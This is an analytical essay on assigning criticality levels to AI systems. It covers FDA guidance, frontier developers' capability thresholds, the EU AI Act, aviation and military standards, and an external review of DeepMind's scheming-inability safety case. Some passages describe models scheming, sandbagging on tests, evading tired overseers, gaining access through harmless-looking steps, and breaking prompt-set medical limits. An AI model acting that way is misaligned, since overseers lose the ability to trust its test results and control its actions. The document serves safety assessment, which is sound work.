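*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) summarises the FDA's 2022 guidance on software that helps professionals make clinical decisions. Such software can avoid being classed as a device if it offers recommendations based on general information, does not direct a specific diagnosis or treatment, and explains its recommendations so that the professional can review them independently. Software for clinical emergencies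 is a device because the decisions are severe and urgent. Software that gives decision support to patients or their carers is also a device. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026.

OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT Health, which it launched the same month, does not settle what the product is intended for. The company said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, reply that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that it has no real safeguards against widespread use for other purposes. They want the FDA to treat it as a medical device.

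American and European law differ in how they treat suppliers that don't specify what their products are for. In the United States, a company that makes no medical claims has a good argument that its chatbot is not a medical device. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot presented as suitable for everything is a high-risk system unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The European approach gives suppliers a reason to say what their products are not for. But in both places, a supplier can change a model's legal class without changing the model, by describing and selling it differently.

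### Do models and people keep to the limits?

Weissman and colleagues tested whether language models would stay within limits like the FDA's. They used the versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 available in May 2024. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. The model could therefore support a professional's judgement but must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency.

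The researchers then sent each model three requests in each of five medical specialties. They asked first about preventive care, then about an emergency, such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran every sequence five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the limit | Llama-3 answers that broke the limit |
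|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

The limit held for preventive care, where there would usually be time to notice a mistake, but failed in emergencies, where there would not. The zeros for preventive care also make Llama-3 look slightly better than it was, because in four of its answers it displayed forbidden advice that somebody could have read before it was replaced with a refusal.

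Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, so most people would probably not call these answers failures. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction, "give adrenaline" is much better than "I can't help with that". This makes the limit hard to enforce, because training a model to be helpful conflicts with a rule that sometimes forbids a helpful answer. The judgement that the advice was appropriate is also open to question, because their table of selected advice lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat an allergic reaction or an opioid overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

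The study is small, and both models are old. The researchers set the limit only through an ordinary prompt, so the results do not show how well stronger restrictions would work. But the published version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025), still supports the narrower conclusion that an instruction to stay within a permitted use is poor evidence that a model will do so. The earlier version suggested that regulators might one day authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to a particular medical use, but added that nobody knows the best way to assess something so broad.

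Suppliers' warnings have also become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) examines models' answers to 500 medical questions and their interpretations of 1,500 medical images. The share of language models' answers that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. For models that interpret images, the share fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. A disclaimer may not stop anyone from following the advice, but without one, many users will never learn that the supplier has limited the permitted uses.

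People certainly ask ChatGPT for health advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations and put 5.7 per cent of messages in a category covering health, fitness, beauty and self-care. By July 2025, users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share would amount to roughly a billion. Many of these must have been harmless questions about exercise or shampoo, but if only one in 1,000 concerned an urgent medical decision, that would be a million a week. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

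Professionals use general-purpose models too. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany. Participants described asking language models for diagnoses they might have missed, typically after forming their own opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That is a sensible way to work, but interviews cannot show how often tired doctors keep to it.

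*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* also describes how suppliers' statements rule out clinical decisions while the public increasingly uses the models to make decisions about health. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

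Developers' usage policies restrict some of these uses. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to provide tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy requires businesses that offer such advice to consumers through its models to have a qualified professional review the output. These rules resemble the airline's requirement that mechanics check each draft. The airline can watch its mechanics, but a supplier with hundreds of millions of users can't easily tell whether a doctor has read an answer.

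A customer may also reject the limits openly. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the government could switch to a supplier with looser limits. A usage policy can therefore restrict how one company's model is used without making the prohibited use any less likely overall.

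Stated limits can still work. Pilots generally keep to an airplane's operating limits, even though these are only written on paper or on a placard. But pilots train for years to use those limits, and they can lose their licences if they ignore them. The airline could train and supervise its mechanics similarly. The supplier of a public chatbot usually knows little more about its users than their email addresses, so it can hardly train or supervise them.

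### Counting foreseeable misuse

Supporters of classifying each use can reply that assessors should include foreseeable misuse. Makers of ordinary products already do this. A ladder company knows that people will stand on the top step despite the warning label, and can design for that. Its list of misuses stays short because people can use a ladder in only a limited number of ways.

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse. This duty would not apply to a system whose intended purpose keeps it out of the high-risk category. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this, because a foreseeable high-risk use of a broadly marketed system can count as an intended one.

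Foreseeable misuse adds only a few entries to the list for the airline's feedback tool, because the airline knows who has an account and what each person's job is. Mechanics may ask about repairs, recruiters may paste in job applications, and pilots may ask about an unfamiliar warning. The airline could assess the tool for these uses as well, or give each group another tool that has been properly assessed for its work, so that nobody needs to use the feedback tool for it.

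It could also check what people type, but sampling will not prove that misuse never happens. If auditors read 300 of a month's 10,000 entries and find no questions about repairs, there could still be nearly 100 in the whole month, by the same arithmetic as for the troubleshooting drafts.

For a public chatbot, counting foreseeable misuse brings back most of the uses that the limits were meant to exclude. A supplier that knows millions of people ask about their health can hardly call medical use unforeseeable, and the same is true of legal problems, electrical repairs and anything else that appears regularly in its records. The supplier can still leave out absurd uses, but most uses that could cause severe harm are not absurd. For example, it is ordinary for a parent to ask how much medicine to give a child.

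Ignoring foreseeable misuse would give the chatbot a low criticality level that doesn't match how people use it. If misuse is counted, the level would be high, but it would be hard to write requirements for uses that nobody has fully listed. Counting misuse can also discourage suppliers from looking for it, since they must then account for each new kind they find. A legal test based on what a reasonable company would expect reduces that temptation, because the test still applies to suppliers that don't look.

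The list of uses will also change over time, because under the Commission's draft, what counts as feasible and foreseeable depends partly on what the system can do. Few people rely on a chatbot for diagnosis if it can barely read an X-ray. If its successor reads X-rays well, many more people will try using it for diagnosis, even if the supplier has not changed its instructions.

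## Can testing what the model is able to do bound the severity?

People can break a rule about what a model is for, but they cannot get it to do something it is unable to do. A model that cannot find weaknesses in software will not help anyone attack a power grid, whether the person asking is a customer, a thief who stole the model or an employee who never read the usage policy. Companies that develop the most advanced models, often called frontier models, therefore class each one by the most dangerous ability it has shown in tests, whatever they sell it for. If A is the set of dangerous abilities that testers have found, and s(a) is the severity of the worst harm that ability a could enable, then:

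class of the model = the maximum of s(a) over every ability a in A.

A developer can draw up this list before it has any customers, because the abilities belong to the model rather than its users. The list is short because developers test for only a few abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale.

### Thresholds at three developers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in the version that took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks.

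| Developer | Threshold | What the model could do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters requests and answers, vets users who need exemptions, protects the model from theft |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses, advises policymakers |
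| | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publishes its assessment of the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| | Automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Strengthens security, logs all critical AI development work, seeks outside review |
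| OpenAI | High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Puts safeguards in place before release |
| | Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Puts safeguards in place during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked | Pose less extreme risks | Looks for these risks earlier |
| | Critical | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody mitigates it | Reviews a safety case before an external launch |

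These scales start about where aviation's scale stops. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The worst outcome of the airline's engine-fire adviser, a crash that kills all 300 people aboard, is in aviation's top class but falls below the harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

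Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on more than ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic accurately heads the column "Capability or usage threshold", because the same model could be above this threshold inside an AI company and below it in a call centre.

### Models classed in 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber abilities. In *Path to Astra* (1 September), it called GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities.

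This is how the method should work. OpenAI did not need to know who would use Astra, or for what, to see that the ability was dangerous and restrict access to it. But it had not decided in advance what the class would require, whereas an aircraft supplier can read all 71 objectives for Level A before it writes any code. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. In August 2026 the company was still strengthening its monitoring and containment of models in training.

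Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and placed it at CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore protects the model as one that could help somebody with basic scientific training make a known weapon, but not as one that could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold that May, it said, to better match the threat it was concerned about. In the April version of the policy, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams of experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to substitute for the specialist, but damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough. The change may well be an improvement, but it means that a model can move into or out of a class without any change in its abilities.

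Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level to leave a margin. According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, the model's cyber abilities are above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

None of these results would help the airline choose a criticality level. Its tool for summarizing passengers' letters would stay at Level E even if it used Astra, and its engine-fire adviser would stay at Level A even if it used a much weaker model.

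### Systemic risk in European law

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses, but it also classifies some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" regardless of their use. A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

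Developers commonly estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵.

This model would be just over the line. Counting computation is useful because a developer can do it before training begins, and others can check the sum. But computation is only a rough indicator of what a model can do, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it. The Act allows for this by letting the provider of a model above the line argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, taking into account factors such as how many businesses use it.

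Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act has no grades within the category, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds some. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also explain how they use the tiers, with a margin for error, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

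Each company defines its own tiers, so one company's second tier may not match another's, whereas Level B in DO-178C means the same thing to every supplier.

### Safety levels and design assurance levels

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL-1 to ASL-5) as a scale of criticality and put the models of the time at ASL-2. They argue that more critical systems require more confidence in their safety claims. Frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262 or DO-178C, so developers must decide for themselves how much work is enough.

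The comparison is good in some respects, because on both scales a higher level requires more work, and the levels describe that work as well as the danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that "AI Safety Levels" was originally Anthropic's name for the safeguards that each level of capability required. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied less on numbered levels and more on written arguments that a model is safe, although it still refers to its "ASL-3 protections".

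| Question | Design assurance level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | The worst effect if a defined function fails | How well a model does on tests of dangerous abilities |
| What does a higher class require? | Stronger evidence that the software meets its requirements | Stronger protection against misuse, theft and sabotage |
| Who defines the classes? | Regulators and industry bodies | Mostly the developer |
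| Who decides whether the work is sufficient? | An aviation authority | The developer's executives |

The second row matters most to the airline. ASL-3 protections include filters that block requests about weapons. The protections aren't designed to check maintenance advice, so they might work perfectly while the model sends a mechanic to the wrong valve. A high safety level therefore can't replace a high design assurance level, even though both sound like measures of how safe a system is.

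The developer's own executives usually make the final decision. At Anthropic, these are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. At OpenAI, management decides on the recommendations of an internal advisory group, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from Anthropic's board, can also request one, though that review may stay private.

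The measures a class requires can also depend on competitors. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, it separated the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument about competition, but it makes the class a weaker commitment. In aviation, the FAA would not accept Level C evidence for a Level A function because a rival manufacturer had flown with weaker evidence.

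### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

A developer that wants to show its model is below a threshold can use an inability argument, which is a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) based on the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing. If the argument succeeds, an assessor does not need to know what every customer will do with the model. If the model does have the ability, developers need to argue instead that controls will stop it from causing harm, or that people can trust it not to.

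Barrett and colleagues (2025) examined an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is supported by two others, that the model, even without safeguards, would not significantly help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Both depend on further claims and eventually on evidence such as test results.

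The researchers then asked how certain each part has to be. They took a small fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. To have about 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

A full safety case is much longer. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 independent components, each 99.3 per cent certain, would give only about 50 per cent confidence in its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to arguments in which every part must hold, and that several lines of evidence for the same claim might give more confidence. Still, they doubt that anyone could reach 99.3 per cent for components that involve predictions, such as what attackers will try next.

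### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett later led a review of an inability argument that Google DeepMind had published for one of its own models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people monitor it. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

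In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how six people reviewed this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

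Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the others' opinions would not influence them. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, modelled the system, and worked out how an AI model inside the company could cause severe harm. They weighed the evidence from DeepMind's tests and then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

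The reviewers found that DeepMind had not analysed how critical the system was, so nobody could judge whether DeepMind's evidence was strong enough. The safety case also did not define severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to state what it means by severe harm.

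They therefore defined severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based the definition on New York's RAISE Act and a scale that a British security agency uses. The loss of an airliner with 300 people aboard counts as severe harm under this definition but not under OpenAI's, so two assessors could disagree about a model's class even if they agreed about everything it could do.

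The reviewers then assessed criticality from three factors, which car engineers also use to set an ASIL:

- *Severity* was at the top of any recognised scale. The possible outcomes included attacks on national infrastructure, worldwide disruption of Google's services and help with a biological weapon.
- *Exposure* was substantial. DeepMind had said that the case covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers thought that even DeepMind alone had enough influence on the world for exposure to be substantial.
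- *Controllability* was uncertain. Scheming is by definition hard to detect, DeepMind had said little about how people would oversee the model, and overseers can become tired, trust a machine too much or believe its false explanations.

The reviewers concluded that the combination pointed to high criticality. In the car industry, the strictest level, ASIL D, requires the highest rating on all three factors. They did not assign a letter, but they said a similar profile in cars or aviation would require the most stringent assurance, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. DeepMind's safety case did not meet that standard. The reviewers added that the rest of the field also fell short, and they praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

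The conclusion is reasonable, but part of it follows from the reviewers' assumptions. They had to guess how widely Google would use the model, and an assessor who assumes that the model is scheming is bound to rate controllability as poor. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They held it to the standard for a release decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

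More importantly, two of the three factors describe the deployment. If DeepMind ran Gemini on an isolated computer and nobody acted on its answers, its abilities would be the same but exposure would be far lower. The review therefore shows that assessors can assign a high criticality level to a general-purpose model's deployment, even with incomplete information, but it doesn't show that they can assign one to the model alone.

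Even the inability that DeepMind claimed depends partly on how the model is deployed. The company set the bar at the stealth of the most skilled humans because it assumed that its normal oversight would catch anyone less skilled. If the oversight is weaker, a less stealthy model could also do severe harm. One of the reviewers' first doubts was whether this was an argument about inability or about control.

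### What a failed test shows

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, testers know that it has the ability. A failure doesn't rule the ability out, because a different prompt, more attempts or better software around the model might have produced a success.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to test results. If a model succeeds at an attack in 1 per cent of attempts, testers who try 50 times have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). An attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step, though it believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

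A model may also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Unlike a pump, a language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, and the reviewers' first counter-case includes the objection that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the highest human level of stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the conclusion DeepMind wanted to draw, that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two judgements about situational awareness. They argue that when nobody can inspect how a model works, tests of its behaviour cannot alone give enough assurance for a highly critical decision.

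This problem grows as models approach a threshold. If a model fails even the easy versions of a task, testers can be fairly confident that it cannot do the hard ones. Once it does well on most of the available tests, they must rely on opinion. Testing therefore bounds severity most firmly for weak models, where assessors need the bound least. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not have to rely on these assessments alone.

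### Tools and updates

A model's abilities also depend on what engineers connect to it. The reviewers described DeepMind's system as 11 components, including memory, access to tools, monitoring software and the people who approve its work. DeepMind had mainly tested one of them, the language model. A model that knows little about its surroundings can learn more from documents the other components supply, and can store what it learns. It could also read files, send requests to other programs and change settings in steps that each look harmless but together give it access nobody meant to grant.

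Testing the complete system can reduce this problem, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what every customer will build. If the airline connects the model to its maintenance records and to a program that messages suppliers, the result is a system the developer never tested.

Updates are harder to allow for in a model than in an ordinary component, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. The reviewers point out that some of the abilities DeepMind hoped to rule out are useful in a product. A model that understands its situation makes a better assistant, and planning helps with ordinary work as well as with stealth. DeepMind expected its argument to cover immediate successors for about four months, but did not say what measurable change would make it stop applying sooner.

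Developers try to leave a margin, as DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. In an early version of its policy, Anthropic wanted a margin that would cover a sixfold increase in the scale of its models. It later conceded that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. This is a sensible way to keep a class up to date, but a customer cannot assume that a model's class will also apply to its successor.

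### Severe harm without a dangerous ability

Capability thresholds are also meant for cases where somebody uses a model's skill to do damage or the model uses it against its developers. The reviewers warn that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm as well. In one of their scenarios, an engineer at Google lets a coding model change the settings that control how a cloud service handles traffic. The change passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing the danger. When traffic rises, the service fails, and payment companies, airlines and hospitals lose the systems they depend on.

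This scenario requires only the ability to write and change code, which is what the engineer wanted the model for. Stealth and situational awareness might make the harm worse, but neither is necessary. Even if DeepMind's tests correctly show that Gemini lacks both, they don't rule out this accident.

People have caused similar accidents without any AI. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers use this case to dispute DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, although the loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold in their definition. Their other example, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, exceeded that threshold.

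For mistakes of this kind, the model in the lower class can be the riskier one. Suppose the airline has to choose between two models for its engine-fire adviser. One is above a cyber threshold, and the other is below every threshold because it is generally less capable. The weaker model is safer if the concern is that a thief might steal it and use it to attack a computer network. But it may be more likely to misread the engine data and tell the crew to shut down the healthy engine.

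## Can limiting what the model controls bound the severity?

With either of those two models, only a pilot can shut down an engine, and the airline can put other equipment between the model's answer and the pilot. An assessor could therefore focus on what the model's output can change before something else stops it. The model would get a low criticality level, or none, and assurance would depend on better-understood parts of the system.

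This approach doesn't require understanding the model. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, treat an AI control system as a black box and derive its safety integrity level from the consequences of its failure and from what else could prevent the harm. A nursing robot that gives patients medicine would surely need a safety integrity level. Whether speech recognition needs one depends on what the rest of the system does with the words.

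### Sharing a catastrophic function

Aviation already lets designers rely on the surrounding system to lower an item's level, within limits. Under ARP4754B, an item that could cause a catastrophe by itself must be Level A. If a catastrophe would take mistakes in two independent items, designers can develop one to Level A and the other to at least Level C, or both to Level B. For a hazardous failure condition, they can develop one to Level B and the other to at least Level D, or both to Level C. Each item must also meet the level that its own worst effect would require.

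The reasoning is that a mistake in one item no longer brings down the airplane, because both items would have to contain mistakes that matter at the same time. The function as a whole stays at Level A, so engineers must examine the division of work with Level A rigour. The probability target for hardware failures does not change either.

This approach works only if the items are independent in two ways. They should do different jobs, so that they don't share a mistake in their requirements. Wheel brakes and thrust reversers, for example, both slow an airplane on the runway but work on different principles. Engineers should also develop the items differently, perhaps with separate teams, programming languages and processors. If both items run on the same operating system, a mistake in that system could defeat both, so the operating system has to be Level A.

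Suppose the airline adds a conventional program that compares the engine-fire adviser's advice with the fire detectors and blanks the screen if they disagree. If the program is Level A and independent of the model, the model's level could fall from A to C, which would reduce what the airline must show about the model. It could not fall to E, even if the program were perfect. Level C still has 62 objectives, and many require comparing the software with detailed requirements that a language model does not have. EASA also does not yet let designers use independent safeguards to lower the level of a learned component.

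### Control categories in military systems

The US Department of Defense's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), classifies software by combining the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control that the software has. It uses control in place of failure probability, which it describes as "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function.

Accidents fall into four severity categories. A catastrophic accident could kill even one person or cost at least $10 million, whereas the FAA's top class involves two or more deaths. A critical accident could leave somebody with a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause an injury that makes somebody miss a day of work, or losses of at least $100,000. Anything less is negligible.

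The table shows the five control categories and the criticality index that results from each combination.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware, with no planned way to detect an error and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
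| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies or carries safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

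An index of 1 requires developers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to do in-depth safety testing. At 2 they can omit the code analysis, and at 3 they can also omit the design analysis. An index of 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have agreed that the software does not affect safety. The FAA's *AC 450.141-1* (2020), a circular on computing systems for commercial space flight, includes a table of the same control categories.

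Taking control away from software reduces the work less than one might expect. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, moving from full autonomy to several independent safeguards changes the criticality index only from 1, the most critical level, to 2.

A project can go ahead without completing the required work, but someone must take responsibility. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme manager must record a high risk, then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. For index 2, the manager records a serious risk instead. This would suit a language model better than requiring a certificate that nobody can obtain, because a project using the model at index 1 or 2 could record the analysis it was unable to do.

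### The airline's four uses

The military standard does not apply to an airline, but its table can show how much each use depends on control. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Use | Severity | Control category | Index | What would change the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summarises passenger feedback | Negligible | 5 | 5 | Engineers rely on the summaries to find defects: 3 or stricter |
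| (b) Drafts troubleshooting steps | Catastrophic | 3 | 2 | Mechanics stop checking the drafts: 1 |
| (c) Advises during an engine fire | Catastrophic | 2 | 1 | The crew has several independent warnings and reliably uses them: 2 |
| (d) Edits any maintenance record | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | The airline limits the agent to records where errors are negligible: 4 |

The feedback tool is in category 5 only as long as safety reports reach the engineers by another route, because the category excludes software that carries safety-significant data, even if that is all it does.

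The troubleshooting drafts are rated more critical under the military table than under aviation's method, which gave them Level C. The aviation assessor counted the mechanic's check as a mitigating factor and lowered the severity to major. In the military table, the check belongs in the control category, so the severity stays catastrophic. Lowering both the severity and the control category would count the same check twice. Category 3 also requires more than one safeguard, such as a second inspection and a test of the repaired system.

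The engine-fire adviser controls no hardware, but it is in category 2 because the crew must act immediately on what it displays. The record-keeping agent is harder to place because the standard describes autonomy as authority over hardware, and the agent only changes data. Category 1 is the closest fit, since mechanics use those data to decide whether to replace a turbine disc and nobody reviews the agent's changes first. If the agent could only propose changes, and an inspector and a stock check had to confirm each one, it could move to category 3.

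### A revision for AI

The military standard has no guidance on AI. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a revision, MIL-STD-882F, that the Air Force drafted in January 2021. The draft's cover letter said that software hazard analysis had assumed deterministic software, which always responds the same way to the same input, and called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft listed a criticality matrix and a criticality index for AI, but both were still under development.

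The revision has not appeared. Instead, in September 2023, the department issued a smaller change to the existing standard to address reducing harm to civilians. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and a new edition would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved. In June 2026, the entry *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023) in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue still listed the 2023 version as the latest.

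Training has moved faster. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, outline an online course for defence engineers with a lesson on an "AI/Machine Learning Safety Function Criticality Index". Green also summarises a Navy engineer's proposal for 14 assurance tasks across five stages, from requirements to testing. One of the proposal's examples, an AI route planner for delivery robots, has a defined function.

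### Taking no credit for the model

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying on the model less than either standard does. They distinguish three ways to make a system dependable: preventing faults, tolerating them, and recovering after a failure. Aviation relies mainly on preventing faults in its software. This requires a detailed understanding of the software, and nobody understands a learned model that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose designing the system to tolerate the model's faults.

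Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between two perspectives on assurance. In the dependability perspective, engineers rely little or not at all on the model behaving well. They surround it with guards, which are separate components that check its outputs and block or replace the bad ones. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers claim assurance for the model itself based on its training and testing.

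One example is an unmanned aircraft that an AI system can fly as it likes within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine where the aircraft is, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. Neither uses AI, so engineers can assure both without examining the model.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to detect what is on the road. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same interpretation of the sensor data would have had the same problem.

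Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers of protection, or defence in depth, as in a nuclear power station. The station's ordinary control system runs the reactor efficiently. A limitation system intervenes if the reactor drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The limitation system still helps by reducing the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

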